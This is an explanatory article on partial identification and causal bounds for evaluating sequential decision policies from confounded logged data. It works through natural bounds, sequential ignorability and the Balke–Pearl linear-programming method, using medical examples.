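# Causal bounds for sequential decisions with unobserved confounding

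## Why do records of past decisions not reveal what a new policy would achieve?

Causal bounds for sequential decisions are lower and upper limits on how well a decision rule would perform, computed from records of decisions that someone else made. A hospital with years of treatment records may want to know what a new treatment rule would achieve before trying it on anyone. If its doctors acted partly on things they never wrote down, and those things also affected how the patients fared, the records don't determine a single answer. They still rule out many answers, and the remaining ones typically form an interval. The econometrician Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning, known as partial identification, from the late 1980s. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl applied it to causal models in the 1990s, and more recent work extends it to reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn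 good rules for acting step by step.

### States, actions and Q-values

A sequential decision problem runs in steps. At each step the decision-maker observes a *state*, such as a patient's recorded condition, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. The state then changes and the next step begins. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *behaviour policy* is the rule that produced the *logged data*, which are the records of states, actions and rewards. It may have depended on information that was not recorded. The *target policy* is the rule whose value we want to know, and it can use only recorded information.

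In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Medical statisticians study a close relative, the dynamic treatment regime, which often has a single final reward and whose state includes the patient's entire history (*A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, 2025). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a two-stage example. A physician starts an alcohol-dependent patient on behavioural therapy or medication, checks over two months whether the patient responds, and then either continues that treatment or moves to a more intensive plan that combines both. The outcome is abstinence over the following year.

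Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives j steps ahead by γ to the power j, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, discounted in this way, from taking action a in state s and following a given policy π afterwards. The *Bellman equation* links the Q-values of successive steps:

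Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π(s′))

The term r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over all next states s′. When γ is below 1, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation, because putting a wrong guess into the right-hand side multiplies its largest error by at most γ. Replacing Q(s′, π(s′)) with the largest Q-value available in s′ gives the equation for the best policy. *Q-learning* is a family of methods that estimate the solution from data.

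For the equation to give the value of a new policy, r and P must describe what happens when someone takes action a in state s. Logged data instead show how often s′ followed when the behaviour policy chose a in state s. The two are usually treated as equal on the grounds that, given the state and the action, the reward and next state have the same distribution whichever policy picked the action. A proof in *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this reasoning. It holds as long as the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result.

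### Seeing an action and imposing it

A *structural causal model* makes the difference precise. It consists of a probability distribution over unrecorded background factors and an equation for each recorded variable, which computes that variable from other variables and the background factors. The equation for the action describes how the doctor decided under the behaviour policy. To impose action a, written do(a), we replace that equation with A = a and leave the others unchanged. P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of the outcome Y among the people who received a, while P(Y | do(a)) is the distribution if everyone received a. Quantities defined with do(a) are called *interventional*.

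Statisticians often express the same idea with *potential outcomes*, where Y(a) is the outcome a particular person would have under action a. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, imagine a patient, Zeus, who dies after a heart transplant and would have lived without it. His two potential outcomes differ, so the transplant had an effect on him. The outcome that occurs equals the potential outcome for the action the person received, a condition called *consistency*. The other potential outcome is unobserved, so an individual's effect generally cannot be computed from data, and most work concerns averages. The share of a population with Y(a) = 1 equals P(Y = 1 | do(a)).

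An *unobserved confounder* is a variable missing from the data that influenced both the action taken and what followed. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where the confounder is the patient's age, distributed evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the older patients. Patients recover under treatment 0 if they are younger than 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if they are younger than a somewhat lower limit, such as 0.3. Everyone who received treatment 0 was too old to recover on either treatment, so the recorded recovery rate is zero for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. If the whole population received the same treatment, treatment 0 would cure 40% and treatment 1 would cure 30%. An analyst who compared the recorded rates without knowing the patients' ages would therefore choose treatment 1, the worse treatment.

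### Two models with the same records

In that example the truth was known, but an analyst has only the records. Suppose a doctor treated half of a clinic's patients with a drug, and 60% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated patients recovered. The doctor saw something about each patient that nobody recorded. What would the recovery rate be if every patient received the drug?

In the first model, the *coin-toss model*, the unrecorded variable U is a fair coin, and the doctor treats the patient when it lands heads. A second background factor N, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of the coin, stands for everything else that affects recovery. A treated patient recovers if N is below 0.6, and an untreated patient recovers if N is below 0.5. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.6.

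In the *responder model*, U = 1 for the half of patients who can respond to the drug. The doctor recognises these patients and treats exactly them. A patient who takes the drug recovers only if U = 1 and N is below 0.6. A patient who goes without it recovers if N is below 0.5, as before. The treated patients are all responders, so 60% of them recover. If everyone took the drug, 60% of the responders would still recover and nobody else would, so the overall recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

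| | Coin-toss model | Responder model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery among the treated | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recovery among the untreated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery if everyone took the drug | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Recovery if nobody took the drug | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three rows fix the whole distribution of the logged data: 30% of patients took the drug and recovered, 20% took it and did not recover, 25% went untreated and recovered, and 25% went untreated and did not recover. Any calculation on that distribution gives the same result for both models, so it cannot be correct for both, because the recovery rate under treatment is 0.6 in the coin-toss model and 0.3 in the responder model. The rate is therefore not *point-identified*, meaning that the distribution of the data and the assumptions do not determine it uniquely. The ranking of the policies is not identified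 either, since treating everyone is better than treating no one in the coin-toss model but worse in the responder model.

The responder model is extreme. Half of the untreated patients recovered, and the model implies that the drug would have prevented all of those recoveries. Someone who knows the drug is harmless can reject the model, but that knowledge comes from outside the records and still does not determine the recovery rate under universal treatment. If the drug makes no difference to the untreated patients, that rate is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and the records are the same.

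Bareinboim and colleagues prove a corresponding result for Markov decision processes with hidden common causes. For any such process, there is another with the same observed transition frequencies and average rewards in every state but different interventional ones. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to incomplete knowledge of the behaviour policy. One can estimate from logged data how often that policy chose each action in each recorded state, but not how its choices varied with the hidden part of the state. Without that information, one can determine neither the transition probabilities nor the value of the target policy.

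### The assumption that closes the gap

Most of the statistical literature on treatment regimes avoids the problem by assuming *sequential ignorability*. Informally, this means that action and outcome have no hidden common cause, given the recorded history. Formally, at every step t, the action Aₜ is independent of all later potential states and outcomes, given the history of states and actions up to that point. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) lists other names for this condition, including sequential randomization, conditional exchangeability and "no unmeasured confounders". The coin-toss model satisfies the condition, but the responder model violates it because knowing that a patient received the drug gives information about what the drug would do for that patient.

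Under sequential ignorability the value of a target policy follows from a formula due to the biostatistician James Robins, the *g-formula*. With two stages it is

E[Y(π)] = Σ P(s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) E[Y | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂]

where the sum runs over all pairs of states s₁ and s₂, and a₁ and a₂ are the actions that the policy π prescribes along the way. Every term on the right is a frequency or an average that one can read off the logged data. Ignorability justifies the use of P(s₂ | s₁, a₁), which describes the patients who happened to receive a₁, for all patients with first state s₁, and it does the same for the last term. The formula also requires consistency and *positivity*: the behaviour policy must have taken each action that the target policy calls for, with some positive probability, in every history where the target policy calls for it.

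The "g" stands for generalized treatment regimes, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains. These include rules that respond to the patient's progress, such as giving antiretroviral drugs to everyone at first and continuing them only for patients whose CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, is still low.

Q-learning relies on the same assumption. It starts at the last stage, estimating Q₂ as the average outcome given the full history and the last action. To get Q₁, it takes the highest Q₂ for each second-stage history and averages these values over the histories that followed a given first state and action. Both steps average over people who happened to receive an action and treat the result as what the action would do.

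These methods work well when the assumption holds. In a version of the alcohol example without hidden common causes, Bareinboim and colleagues evaluate the policy of starting with behavioural therapy and then moving to the combined plan. They use both the backward recursion and a method that reweights each record by how much more or less likely the target policy was to produce its actions. Both give an expected outcome of 0.676 on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the value from the model's equations. In the clinic example, where ages are hidden, both methods estimate a recovery rate of zero under treatment 0, but the true rate is 40%.

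*Deep Bayesian Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes with a Long Follow-up Time* (2021) states that sequential ignorability cannot be statistically verified and depends on the researchers' expert knowledge being correct. The drug example shows why, since one model satisfies the assumption and the other does not, yet both produce the same records. In medicine there is often reason to doubt the assumption. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) considers a doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment over many visits using a recorded blood measurement and possibly other, unrecorded information. Doctors commonly work this way. In reinforcement learning the assumption is often tacit; according to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers generally assume from the start that there is no confounding.

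### Where the Bellman equation goes wrong

Let u stand for the value of the hidden variable. The probability of reaching s′ after someone imposes a, and the frequency of s′ among the records where the behaviour policy chose a, are

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s)

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s, a)

with both sums over u. The mechanism P(s′ | s, a, u) is the same in both lines. Only the weights differ. An imposed action reaches people with the mix of hidden values that is normal for their state, whereas the logged action reached a selected mix, because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, conditioning on the action "carries information about the confounder". In the responder model, half of all patients are responders, but all of the treated ones are. The Bellman equation for a target policy needs the first line, and the same goes for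 the reward term. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that under hidden confounding only the interventional distribution gives an unbiased evaluation.

The error grows with each step of the recursion. Suppose a patient must respond to the drug at each of three visits to complete a course, and the responder model describes every visit, with U drawn independently each time (a memoryless confounder; hidden variables that persist across visits raise further problems). For a policy that always treats, observed frequencies give a completion rate of 0.6³, or 21.6%. The true rate is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so an overestimate by a factor of two at each visit becomes a factor of eight over the course.

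A wrong Q-function can also make actions with different values look equally good. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an inventory problem with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, in which an unrecorded factor affects the manager's decision, the next day's stock and the profit. In the records, the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of state and action, so a Bellman equation built on them gives all four Q-values as 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. If one imposes the actions instead, the average profit in each state is 0.82 for one action and 0.18 for the other, and the optimal Q-values are 8.2 and 7.56. The recorded transitions are also misleading. In one case, the store is full the next day with frequency 0.1 in the records but with probability 0.82 when the action is imposed. An analyst who breaks the ties between the naive Q-values the wrong way in both states gets a policy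 worth 1.8, while the optimal policy is worth 8.2.

### Why more records do not help

An estimate from logged data is uncertain for two reasons. *Sampling error* arises because the records cover a finite number of people. With 1,000 patients in the drug example, about 500 of them treated, the 95% margin of error around the recovery rate of the treated is roughly 4 percentage points. With a million patients, it falls to about 0.14 points. *Identification failure* is the gap between 0.6 and 0.3, which does not shrink as the sample grows. If the responder model is true, a larger sample is more misleading in one respect, because the confidence interval narrows around 0.6 and its lower end moves further from the correct answer, 0.3.

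Theoretical work usually sets sampling error aside at first. Kallus and Zhou start from what they call a population viewpoint, assuming that the distribution of the logged data is known exactly, and turn to finite samples later. Data from a trial that assigned the drug at random would help, however, because the recovery rate would be near 0.3 in the responder model and near 0.6 in the coin-toss model. Bareinboim and colleagues recount that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced random assignment into field experiments for much the same reason. Farmers tended to apply pesticides to their best land, so the treated plots would have looked better even if the pesticide had no effect.

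### What the records still determine

Without a trial or an assumption as strong as ignorability, one can still ask which values of a quantity are compatible with the distribution of the data and the assumptions. These values form its *identified set*. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define it as the set of values obtained by imposing the target policy in every causal model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the distribution of the data. For the recovery rate under universal treatment, the set includes 0.3, 0.55 and 0.6.

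Bounds are valid if they enclose the identified set, and *sharp* if they cannot be tightened without further data or assumptions. In the drug example, bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 are valid but loose. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug cannot be below 0.3, because the 30% of patients who took it and recovered would do so again. A rate of exactly 0.3 is possible under the responder model, so 0.3 is a sharp lower bound. The same reasoning gives the upper bound and leads to the natural bounds of Manski and Robins in the next section. Sharpness depends on the assumptions. Adding sequential ignorability shrinks the identified set to the single value 0.6. Point identification is thus the special case where the lower and upper bounds are equal.

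The set also depends on the policy. For the behaviour policy it is a single point, however strong the confounding, because the records show directly how that policy performed. The doctor's patients recovered at a rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 in both the coin-toss model and the responder model. For a policy that copies only the doctor's frequencies and treats a random half of the patients, the set contains both 0.55, from the coin-toss model, and 0.40, from the responder model, where random assignment no longer directs the drug to the patients who respond to it.

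## What do the records imply about one action with no further assumptions?

Suppose we want to know the average outcome if everyone received some action a. The logged data show outcomes under a only for the people who received it, but an outcome such as recovery must lie between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). We get the lower *natural bound* by assigning everyone else the worst possible outcome, and the upper bound by assigning them the best. Robins published these bounds in 1989. Manski presented his version the same year in a working paper, *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989), which became a journal article in 1990. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, say the two derived them independently. Some authors call them "worst-case" or "no assumptions" bounds. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*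 (2023) calls them "natural bounds" and notes that they hold whatever the causal structure behind the data.

### Splitting the average

Everyone in the records either received a or did not, so the average of the potential outcome Y(a) has two parts:

E[Y(a)] = E[Y(a) | A = a] P(A = a) + E[Y(a) | A ≠ a] P(A ≠ a)

By consistency, the people who received a have Y(a) as their recorded outcome, so the first average is simply E[Y | A = a]. The two probabilities are also in the records. That leaves one unknown, E[Y(a) | A ≠ a], the average outcome that the other people would have had under a. If every outcome lies between a lowest value L and a highest value H, this average does too, and therefore

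lower limit = E[Y | A = a] P(A = a) + L × P(A ≠ a)

upper limit = E[Y | A = a] P(A = a) + H × P(A ≠ a)

The interval has width (H − L) × P(A ≠ a). The only quantity in the records that affects this width is the share of people who did not take the action. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) derives the same formula for any variable that is missing for part of a population, such as income when some people decline to report it.

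In the drug example of the previous section, the doctor treated half of the patients, and 60% of those treated recovered. If everyone took the drug, this half would contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the recovery rate. The untreated half would contribute between 0 and 0.5, so the rate lies in [0.30, 0.80]. If nobody took the drug, the untreated half would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the treated half between 0 and 0.5, so the rate lies in [0.25, 0.75].

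The label "no assumptions" is a slight exaggeration. Richardson and colleagues still assume that the records are a random sample of the population and that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. A vaccine would violate the second assumption because it also protects people around the recipient.

Limiting the average outcome also requires knowing the outcome's range. Manski shows that without a known range, the records put no limit on the average, because even a small group of people with enormous outcomes can move it by any amount. The median can sometimes be limited without a known range. Suppose 70% of patients took a drug and the outcome is survival time. If the other 30% would all have died at once on the drug, then they and the shortest-lived 20 of every 70 treated patients would make up the lower half of the population, so the median would be the 29th percentile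 of survival among the treated. If the other 30% would all have outlived the treated patients, the median would be the 71st percentile. The median if everyone took the drug must lie between these two recorded survival times. If fewer than half of the patients had taken the drug, this method would give no limit on either side.

### Why the limits cannot be tightened

To prove that the bounds [0.30, 0.80] are sharp, we need, for each end, a causal model that reproduces the records exactly and attains that value. The responder model does this for the lower end. For the upper end, we change one equation in that model so that patients with U = 0 always recover on the drug instead of never. Treating everyone then gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. The records stay the same because no patient with U = 0 took the drug.

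The same construction works for any value v between the limits, whatever the data. Let the hidden variable consist of the action that the decision-maker is going to choose for a person, together with the outcome that this person would have under each action. Among people for whom the choice is a, draw Y(a) from the recorded outcomes of those who received a. Among the others, draw Y(a) from any distribution with average

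e = (v − E[Y | A = a] P(A = a)) / P(A ≠ a)

This average is possible because e lies between L and H exactly when v lies between the two limits. We fill in the remaining potential outcomes the same way, using the recorded outcomes wherever the choice matches the action. The model reproduces the logged data because the invented values belong to actions that people did not receive. Imposing a on everybody gives an average outcome of v, so the identified set is the whole interval. Alvarez and Ferrando use this kind of construction as one step in proving that their multi-stage bounds are sharp.

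The models at the two ends require a decision-maker whose choices separate the patients perfectly according to what an action would do for them. Richardson and colleagues note that analysts might consider such extreme associations unrealistic. This is often reasonable, but analysts can't derive that judgement about doctors and drugs from the records.

### The difference between two actions

The effect of the drug is the recovery rate if everyone took it minus the rate if nobody did. It is at least 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.45 and at most 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Both bounds are attainable because the two unknown averages, the recovery rate of untreated patients had they taken the drug and that of treated patients had they not, concern different people and can vary independently. At −0.45, every treated patient would have recovered without the drug and no untreated patient would have recovered with it.

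An interval of width 1 is unavoidable here. Let p be the share of people who received action 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the recorded average outcomes under actions 1 and 0. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the limits on the difference are

lower = p m₁ − (1 − p) m₀ − p = −[p(1 − m₁) + (1 − p) m₀]

upper = p m₁ + (1 − p) − (1 − p) m₀ = p m₁ + (1 − p)(1 − m₀)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives p + (1 − p) = 1, which is the width of the interval. The upper limit is a sum of nonnegative terms and the lower limit is minus such a sum, so the interval always contains zero. For an outcome like recovery, the upper limit is the share of patients who either took the drug and recovered or did not take it and did not recover. In the example, these groups make up 30% and 25% of all patients, so the upper limit is 0.55. The other 45% give a lower limit of −0.45.

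Before looking at the data, one knows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. The data halve this range, as both Manski and Richardson and colleagues observe. However, they never determine the sign of the difference.

Zero always remains possible because any set of records is compatible with a model in which the action makes no difference to anyone, so that each person would have had the recorded outcome under every action. In that model, every policy's value is the average outcome in the records, which is 0.55 in the example. Every policy's interval must therefore contain this number, as both [0.30, 0.80] and [0.25, 0.75] do. With a single decision and no further assumptions, logged data can never prove that one policy is better than another, or better than what the doctors were already doing.

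That remains true even when the recorded difference is large. Richardson and colleagues use a simplified version of a hypothetical study from Robins's 1989 paper, with 2,000 HIV patients. In it, 1,400 patients chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not, and 500 died in each group. The death rate was about 36% with the drug and 83% without it, a difference of −0.48. The natural bounds on the effect run from −0.70 to 0.30. The effect would be 0.30 if every patient who went without AZT had a hidden trait that made the drug fatal, and every patient who took AZT lacked the trait and would have survived without the drug. In that case, 1,100 of the 2,000 patients would die if everyone took AZT, and 500 would die if nobody did.

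With more than two actions, the interval for a difference is wider still. For actions a and b and outcomes between 0 and 1, its width is the sum of the widths of the two separate intervals, 2 − P(a) − P(b). If a doctor chose each of ten doses equally often, the interval for the difference between any two doses would have width 1.8, out of a possible 2.

### Bounds within a state

A policy in a sequential problem chooses its action after seeing the state, so we need the bounds separately for each state s. The derivation is unchanged except that every quantity now refers to people in that state:

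E[Y | s, a] P(a | s) + L × P(not a | s) ≤ E[Y(a) | s] ≤ E[Y | s, a] P(a | s) + H × P(not a | s)

When the outcome Y is the immediate reward, these limits bound the reward term of the Bellman equation. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a study of how to place hospital patients to reduce deaths, applies the formula to patients with given recorded characteristics and calls it the most conservative of the bounding methods it uses.

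Averaging the limits over states gives an interval for a policy that picks one action in each state. Its width is the range of the outcome times the share of people whose recorded action differs from the one the policy prescribes. Suppose a written guideline uses only recorded information and doctors depart from it for 10% of patients. If 63% of all patients received the prescribed treatment and recovered, full adherence would give a recovery rate between 63% and 73%, whatever the hidden reasons for the departures. For a policy that prescribes the same action to everyone, splitting the records by state does not narrow the interval unless the possible range of the outcome differs between states, because averaging the limits over the states gives back the original ones.

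The bounds can condition on a state only if it precedes the action. The natural bounds also apply to a whole series of actions treated as a single action, under any form of hidden confounding. But *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023), which is about testing simulations against real-world data, explains that such bounds can condition only on the first observation. The later states that would have followed the series are missing for everyone who received different actions. The intervals also widen quickly as the series gets longer. If a doctor treats a random half of the patients at each of three visits, one patient in eight gets the drug every time, and the interval for always treating covers seven eighths of the outcome range.

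### Bounds on the next state

The Bellman equation also needs the probability of each next state when someone imposes an action. These bounds require no new argument. Take as the outcome a variable that equals 1 if the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of s′, and its range is 0 to 1, so

P(s′, a | s) ≤ P(s′ | s, do(a)) ≤ P(s′, a | s) + P(not a | s)

The lower limit is the share of people in state s who received a and then moved to s′. The upper limit adds the share who did not receive a, as if all of them would have moved to s′ had they received it.

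Alvarez and Ferrando work this out for an invented clinic whose patients have a low, medium or high level of a biomarker, with high being bad. Among patients at the medium level, 70% received intensive treatment and 30% standard treatment. The limits on their level at the next visit are as follows.

| Next level | Intensive: recorded frequency | Intensive: limits if imposed | Standard: recorded frequency | Standard: limits if imposed |
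|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.225 to 0.925 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.76 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.015 to 0.715 |

The three probabilities for a treatment must still add up to 1, so they cannot all be at their upper limits, which add up to 1.6 for intensive treatment. Each next state gets at least its lower limit, and any distribution of the remaining 0.30 over the states is compatible with the records.

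Standard treatment looks better in the recorded frequencies, but its intervals are more than twice as wide because fewer patients received it. At the high level, where only 10% of patients got standard treatment, its intervals are each 0.90 wide, compared with 0.10 for intensive treatment. If nobody took an action in a given state, the interval for that action runs from 0 to 1. This is a problem when looking for a better policy, because a policy that departs from common practice relies on the actions about which the records are least informative.

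### Are such wide intervals worth having?

Manski's case for reporting them rests partly on researchers' incentives. In his 1992 paper he argues that scientists reward strong, novel findings and the public rewards clear policy advice, which tempts researchers to make assumptions they can't defend. Researchers with the same data but different assumptions then reach different conclusions, and no further analysis of those data can settle the dispute. He would rather start with what the data imply on their own and then ask what each additional assumption contributes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) cites the principle behind this, Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which conclusions become less believable as one assumes more.

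One of his examples shows how a convenient assumption can mislead. To illustrate with numbers, suppose tutoring adds 5 points to every pupil's test score, and a school tutors exactly those pupils who would score below 50 even with tutoring. Suppose also that no pupil would score between 45 and 50 without tutoring. Every tutored pupil then scores below 50, and every untutored pupil scores at least 50. An analyst who assumes no hidden confounding will conclude that tutoring does harm, though it helps every pupil. The natural bounds would contain the true effect of 5 points.

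The obvious complaint about worst-case bounds is that they rule out very little. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such bounds on an effect often uninteresting in practice because they often cover zero, as they always do for two actions. It also says that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave up the idea because the results were so conservative. Wide intervals can remain a problem even after analysts add assumptions. *Nonparametric bounds in two‐sample summary‐data Mendelian randomization* examines studies that use genetic variants as instruments, which provide extra information about an effect. In two real datasets with strong causal effects, the bounds failed to detect either effect.

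I think this complaint is right about comparing actions but overstated for single policies. Natural bounds are not enough to choose between two treatments without a rule for what to do when their intervals overlap. But the interval in the guideline example was 10 points wide, which may be narrow enough for a hospital that only needs to know whether full adherence would keep recovery above 60%.

The bounds also show how much of a conclusion comes from assumptions. In the drug example, an analyst who assumes sequential ignorability reports that the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.10. The records alone allow any effect from −0.45 to 0.55, so it is the assumption that narrows the interval to a single number and implies a positive effect. Readers who see both results can focus their debate on the assumption. If they find the ends of the interval absurd, their reason may itself be a usable assumption,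 such as that the drug harms nobody.

Studies that assumed no unmeasured confounding had found that right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to take measurements, raised 30-day mortality among intensive-care patients. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* recounts that Bhattacharya and colleagues then computed bounds that allow for any amount of such confounding, and found either no effect or a protective one. They needed an instrument to do this, since natural bounds could not have excluded harm. Their result still suggests that the earlier finding of harm depended a good deal on assuming no unmeasured confounding.

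## How does a causal model yield the tightest bounds?

The natural bounds follow from a short argument about averages, and a separate construction proves that they are sharp. Once an analyst adds an assumption, such as an instrument, it is much harder to tell whether an argument by hand has used everything that the records and the assumption imply. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, make finding the bounds a routine calculation. They replace the hidden variable with a finite list of response types and treat each type's share of the population as an unknown. They then compute the smallest and largest values of the causal quantity over all shares that reproduce the records.

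### Response types

A hidden variable may combine a patient's age, genes and habits, and it may have infinitely many values. But if the drug and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, a patient's recovery can depend on the drug in only four ways. *Analysis of the Binary Instrumental Variable Model* (Richardson and Robins, 2010) calls the four kinds of patient "never recover", "helped" (they recover only with the drug), "hurt" (they recover only without it) and "always recover". Hidden values that lead to the same reactions are interchangeable for any question about the drug and recovery, so we can merge them. Each merged group is a *response type*, which specifies how a person would react to every value of the variables that affect them.

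In the drug example of the earlier sections, the doctor's choice also depends on the hidden variable, and it can go two ways. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 types. Let q(untreated, helped) be the share of patients whom the doctor leaves untreated and whom the drug would help, and so on. The records fix four sums:

q(treated, helped) + q(treated, always) = 0.30

q(treated, never) + q(treated, hurt) = 0.20

q(untreated, hurt) + q(untreated, always) = 0.25

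q(untreated, never) + q(untreated, helped) = 0.25

If everyone took the drug, the "helped" and "always recover" patients would recover. Treated patients of these two types make up 0.30 of the population. For untreated patients, q(untreated, helped) and q(untreated, always) can each be anything from 0 to 0.25, so the recovery rate lies between 0.30 and 0.80, which are again the natural bounds. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, writes out the same eight-type problem in general form. The responder model is one of the solutions that attain the lower bound. Its untreated patients are half "hurt" and half "never recover". Its treated patients, as shares of the population, are 0.25 "always recover", 0.05 "helped" and 0.20 "never recover".

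A problem of this kind is a *linear program*. One minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns that cannot be negative and must satisfy linear equations. *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (2025) gives the general form:

minimise or maximise c·q, subject to Rq = p, q ≥ 0 and shares that add up to 1

Here q lists each type's share, and p lists the recorded frequencies. Each row of the matrix R marks the types that produce one kind of record, and c lists each type's contribution to the causal quantity. Standard algorithms solve such programs exactly.

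The bounds are sharp because every causal model that reproduces the records has a set of shares that satisfies the equations, and every such set of shares is itself a causal model, in which each person draws a type at random and behaves accordingly. Every value between the two limits is also possible, because any weighted average of two solutions is a solution.

The same bounds hold if each person's response is partly random. A patient in a given condition may, for example, have a 70% chance of recovering on the drug. For averages, a hundred such patients are equivalent to seventy who would certainly recover and thirty who certainly would not. *Causal Bounds and Observable Constraints for Non-deterministic Models* (Ramsahai, 2012) derives the same bounds with a hidden variable that determines only the probabilities of responses, and cites cancer-causing mutations as a case where fixed responses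 are unrealistic.

### A randomised offer of treatment

Balke and Pearl's main application is a trial that randomises the offer of a treatment, where some patients do not comply. Patients who decline the treatment may differ from those who accept it, so the treatment taken and the outcome may have hidden common causes. The offer is an *instrument*, a variable that influences which action people take, is independent of the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the action. Randomisation supports the independence condition, and a placebo helps rule out a direct effect of the offer on the outcome.

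The action can now depend on the offer in four ways. Richardson and Robins distinguish never takers, who decline the treatment whether or not it is offered; compliers, who take it only if offered; defiers, who take it only if not offered; and always takers, who take it either way. Combined with the four outcome types, these give sixteen response types. The following table lists which types can produce each kind of record.

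| Offer | Treatment taken | Outcome | Compliance types | Outcome types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not recovered | Never taker, complier | Never recover, helped |
| No | No | Recovered | Never taker, complier | Hurt, always recover |
| No | Yes | Not recovered | Defier, always taker | Never recover, hurt |
| No | Yes | Recovered | Defier, always taker | Helped, always recover |
| Yes | No | Not recovered | Never taker, defier | Never recover, helped |
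| Yes | No | Recovered | Never taker, defier | Hurt, always recover |
| Yes | Yes | Not recovered | Complier, always taker | Never recover, hurt |
| Yes | Yes | Recovered | Complier, always taker | Helped, always recover |

Each row gives one equation. Let Z be the offer, A the treatment taken and Y the outcome, with 1 for yes. The last row becomes

P(Y = 1, A = 1 | Z = 1) = q(complier, helped) + q(complier, always) + q(always taker, helped) + q(always taker, always)

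This setup relies on both assumptions about the instrument. The offer is random, so the same shares q appear in the equations for both groups, and it has no direct effect, so four outcome types are enough. The average effect of the treatment, which is the total share of "helped" patients minus the total share of "hurt" patients, is also linear in q.

The records do not determine the shares because, as Richardson and Robins point out, the sixteen shares have 15 degrees of freedom and the recorded frequencies have only 6. The data contain no information about how never takers would fare with the treatment or how always takers would fare without it.

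In *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, Balke and Pearl (1997) apply the method to 337 participants in a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine. They count participants as treated if they were assigned the drug and took at least 50 units of it on the trial's dosage scale, and as responding if their cholesterol fell by at least 28 points. The recorded frequencies are as follows.

| | Assigned placebo | Assigned drug |
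|---|---|---|
| Untreated, no response | 0.919 | 0.315 |
| Untreated, response | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Treated, no response | 0 | 0.139 |
| Treated, response | 0 | 0.473 |

One can solve this case by hand. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so there are no defiers or always takers, and the response rate if nobody took it is exactly 0.081. In the drug group, 0.612 of the participants took the drug, and 0.473 both took it and responded. The 0.388 who did not take it are never takers, whose response to the drug is unknown. If everyone took the drug, the response rate would be at least 0.473 and at most 0.473 + 0.388 = 0.861. Subtracting 0.081 gives an effect between 0.392 and 0.780.

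Random assignment reduces the interval's width from 1 under the natural bounds to 0.388, the share of people who did not comply. It also establishes that the drug works. A direct comparison of treated and untreated participants gives 0.662, which lies inside the interval, but the data give no reason to prefer it to any other value there. Balke and Pearl caution that their result does not translate into a dosage policy, because they reduced a continuous dose to two categories.

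Balke and Pearl's method is less informative about rare outcomes. Palmer, Ramsahai and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bounds for the average causal effect*, reproduce their analysis of a vitamin A trial in 450 villages. About 99.4% of the children in the control villages survived, and about a fifth of the children in the treatment villages did not get the supplement. The supplement's effect on survival lies between −19.5 and +0.5 percentage points. The lower limit corresponds to a model in which the supplement would have killed every child in the treatment villages who did not get it, which is as extreme as the models behind the natural bounds.

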